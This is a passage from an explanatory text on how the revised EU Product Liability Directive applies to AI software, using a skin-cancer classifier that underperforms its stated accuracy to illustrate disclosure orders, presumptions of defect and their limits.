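An injured patient usually wants compensation, which Article 15 does not provide. Under a 1985 EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for injuries it causes, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. But the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

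The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or a remote server, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer and cannot use a licence to exclude liability to an injured person, which weakens the barrier that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

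A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single error doesn't prove a defect. The skin-cancer classifier described earlier had a promised accuracy of 94%, but made 900 errors in 10,000 cases instead of the expected 600. A patient whose melanoma it missed knows of only one error and can't inspect the model.

The directive gives this patient a way to obtain the other figures. Once the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order may cover documents the developer has to compile from existing data, such as a count of errors across all clinics. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence to be easy to understand, so that the developer can't just hand over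 a file of model weights.

If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the damage is typical of an established defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

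These rules could change the result for the 900 patients, each of whom had only a one-in-three chance of being among the extra 300. Suppose a court finds the classifier defective because it makes 50% more errors than promised. A late diagnosis is typical of that defect, so a patient with a missed melanoma could benefit from the presumption. The developer would reply that two-thirds of the errors would have happened anyway. Courts will have to decide whether that statistic is enough to rebut the presumption. If it is, patients with nothing to distinguish their cases will still lose; otherwise, the developer may have to pay for many errors that a classifier of the promised quality would also have made.

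The AI Act's requirements could help patients prove a defect, but for medical devices they won't apply until August 2028. Until then, patients can rely on the existing safety rules for such devices. Even after that, it will be hard to show that a product was less robust than is "appropriate" if no standard defines the word precisely. It should be much easier to show that the classifier's accuracy was 91% when the instructions stated 94%, so the duty to declare accuracy may be more useful in court than the duty to be robust.

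A developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. The argument would be weak for a model that fails on images from a new camera, because researchers have described such failures for years.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty model therefore has to rely on other laws, as would a business like Lemkin's that loses its database. Even if the directive had applied in Britain, it would not have covered the money that subpostmasters paid to make up Horizon's false shortfalls. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to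 make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

A disclosure order is also of little use if the evidence doesn't exist. A developer who never recorded which camera took each picture can't say whether the errors came from one type of camera. Before 2009, Fujitsu had no logs of its most powerful user accounts on Horizon, so no court order could have produced them. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and those logs may matter as much to an injured person as the rules on liability.
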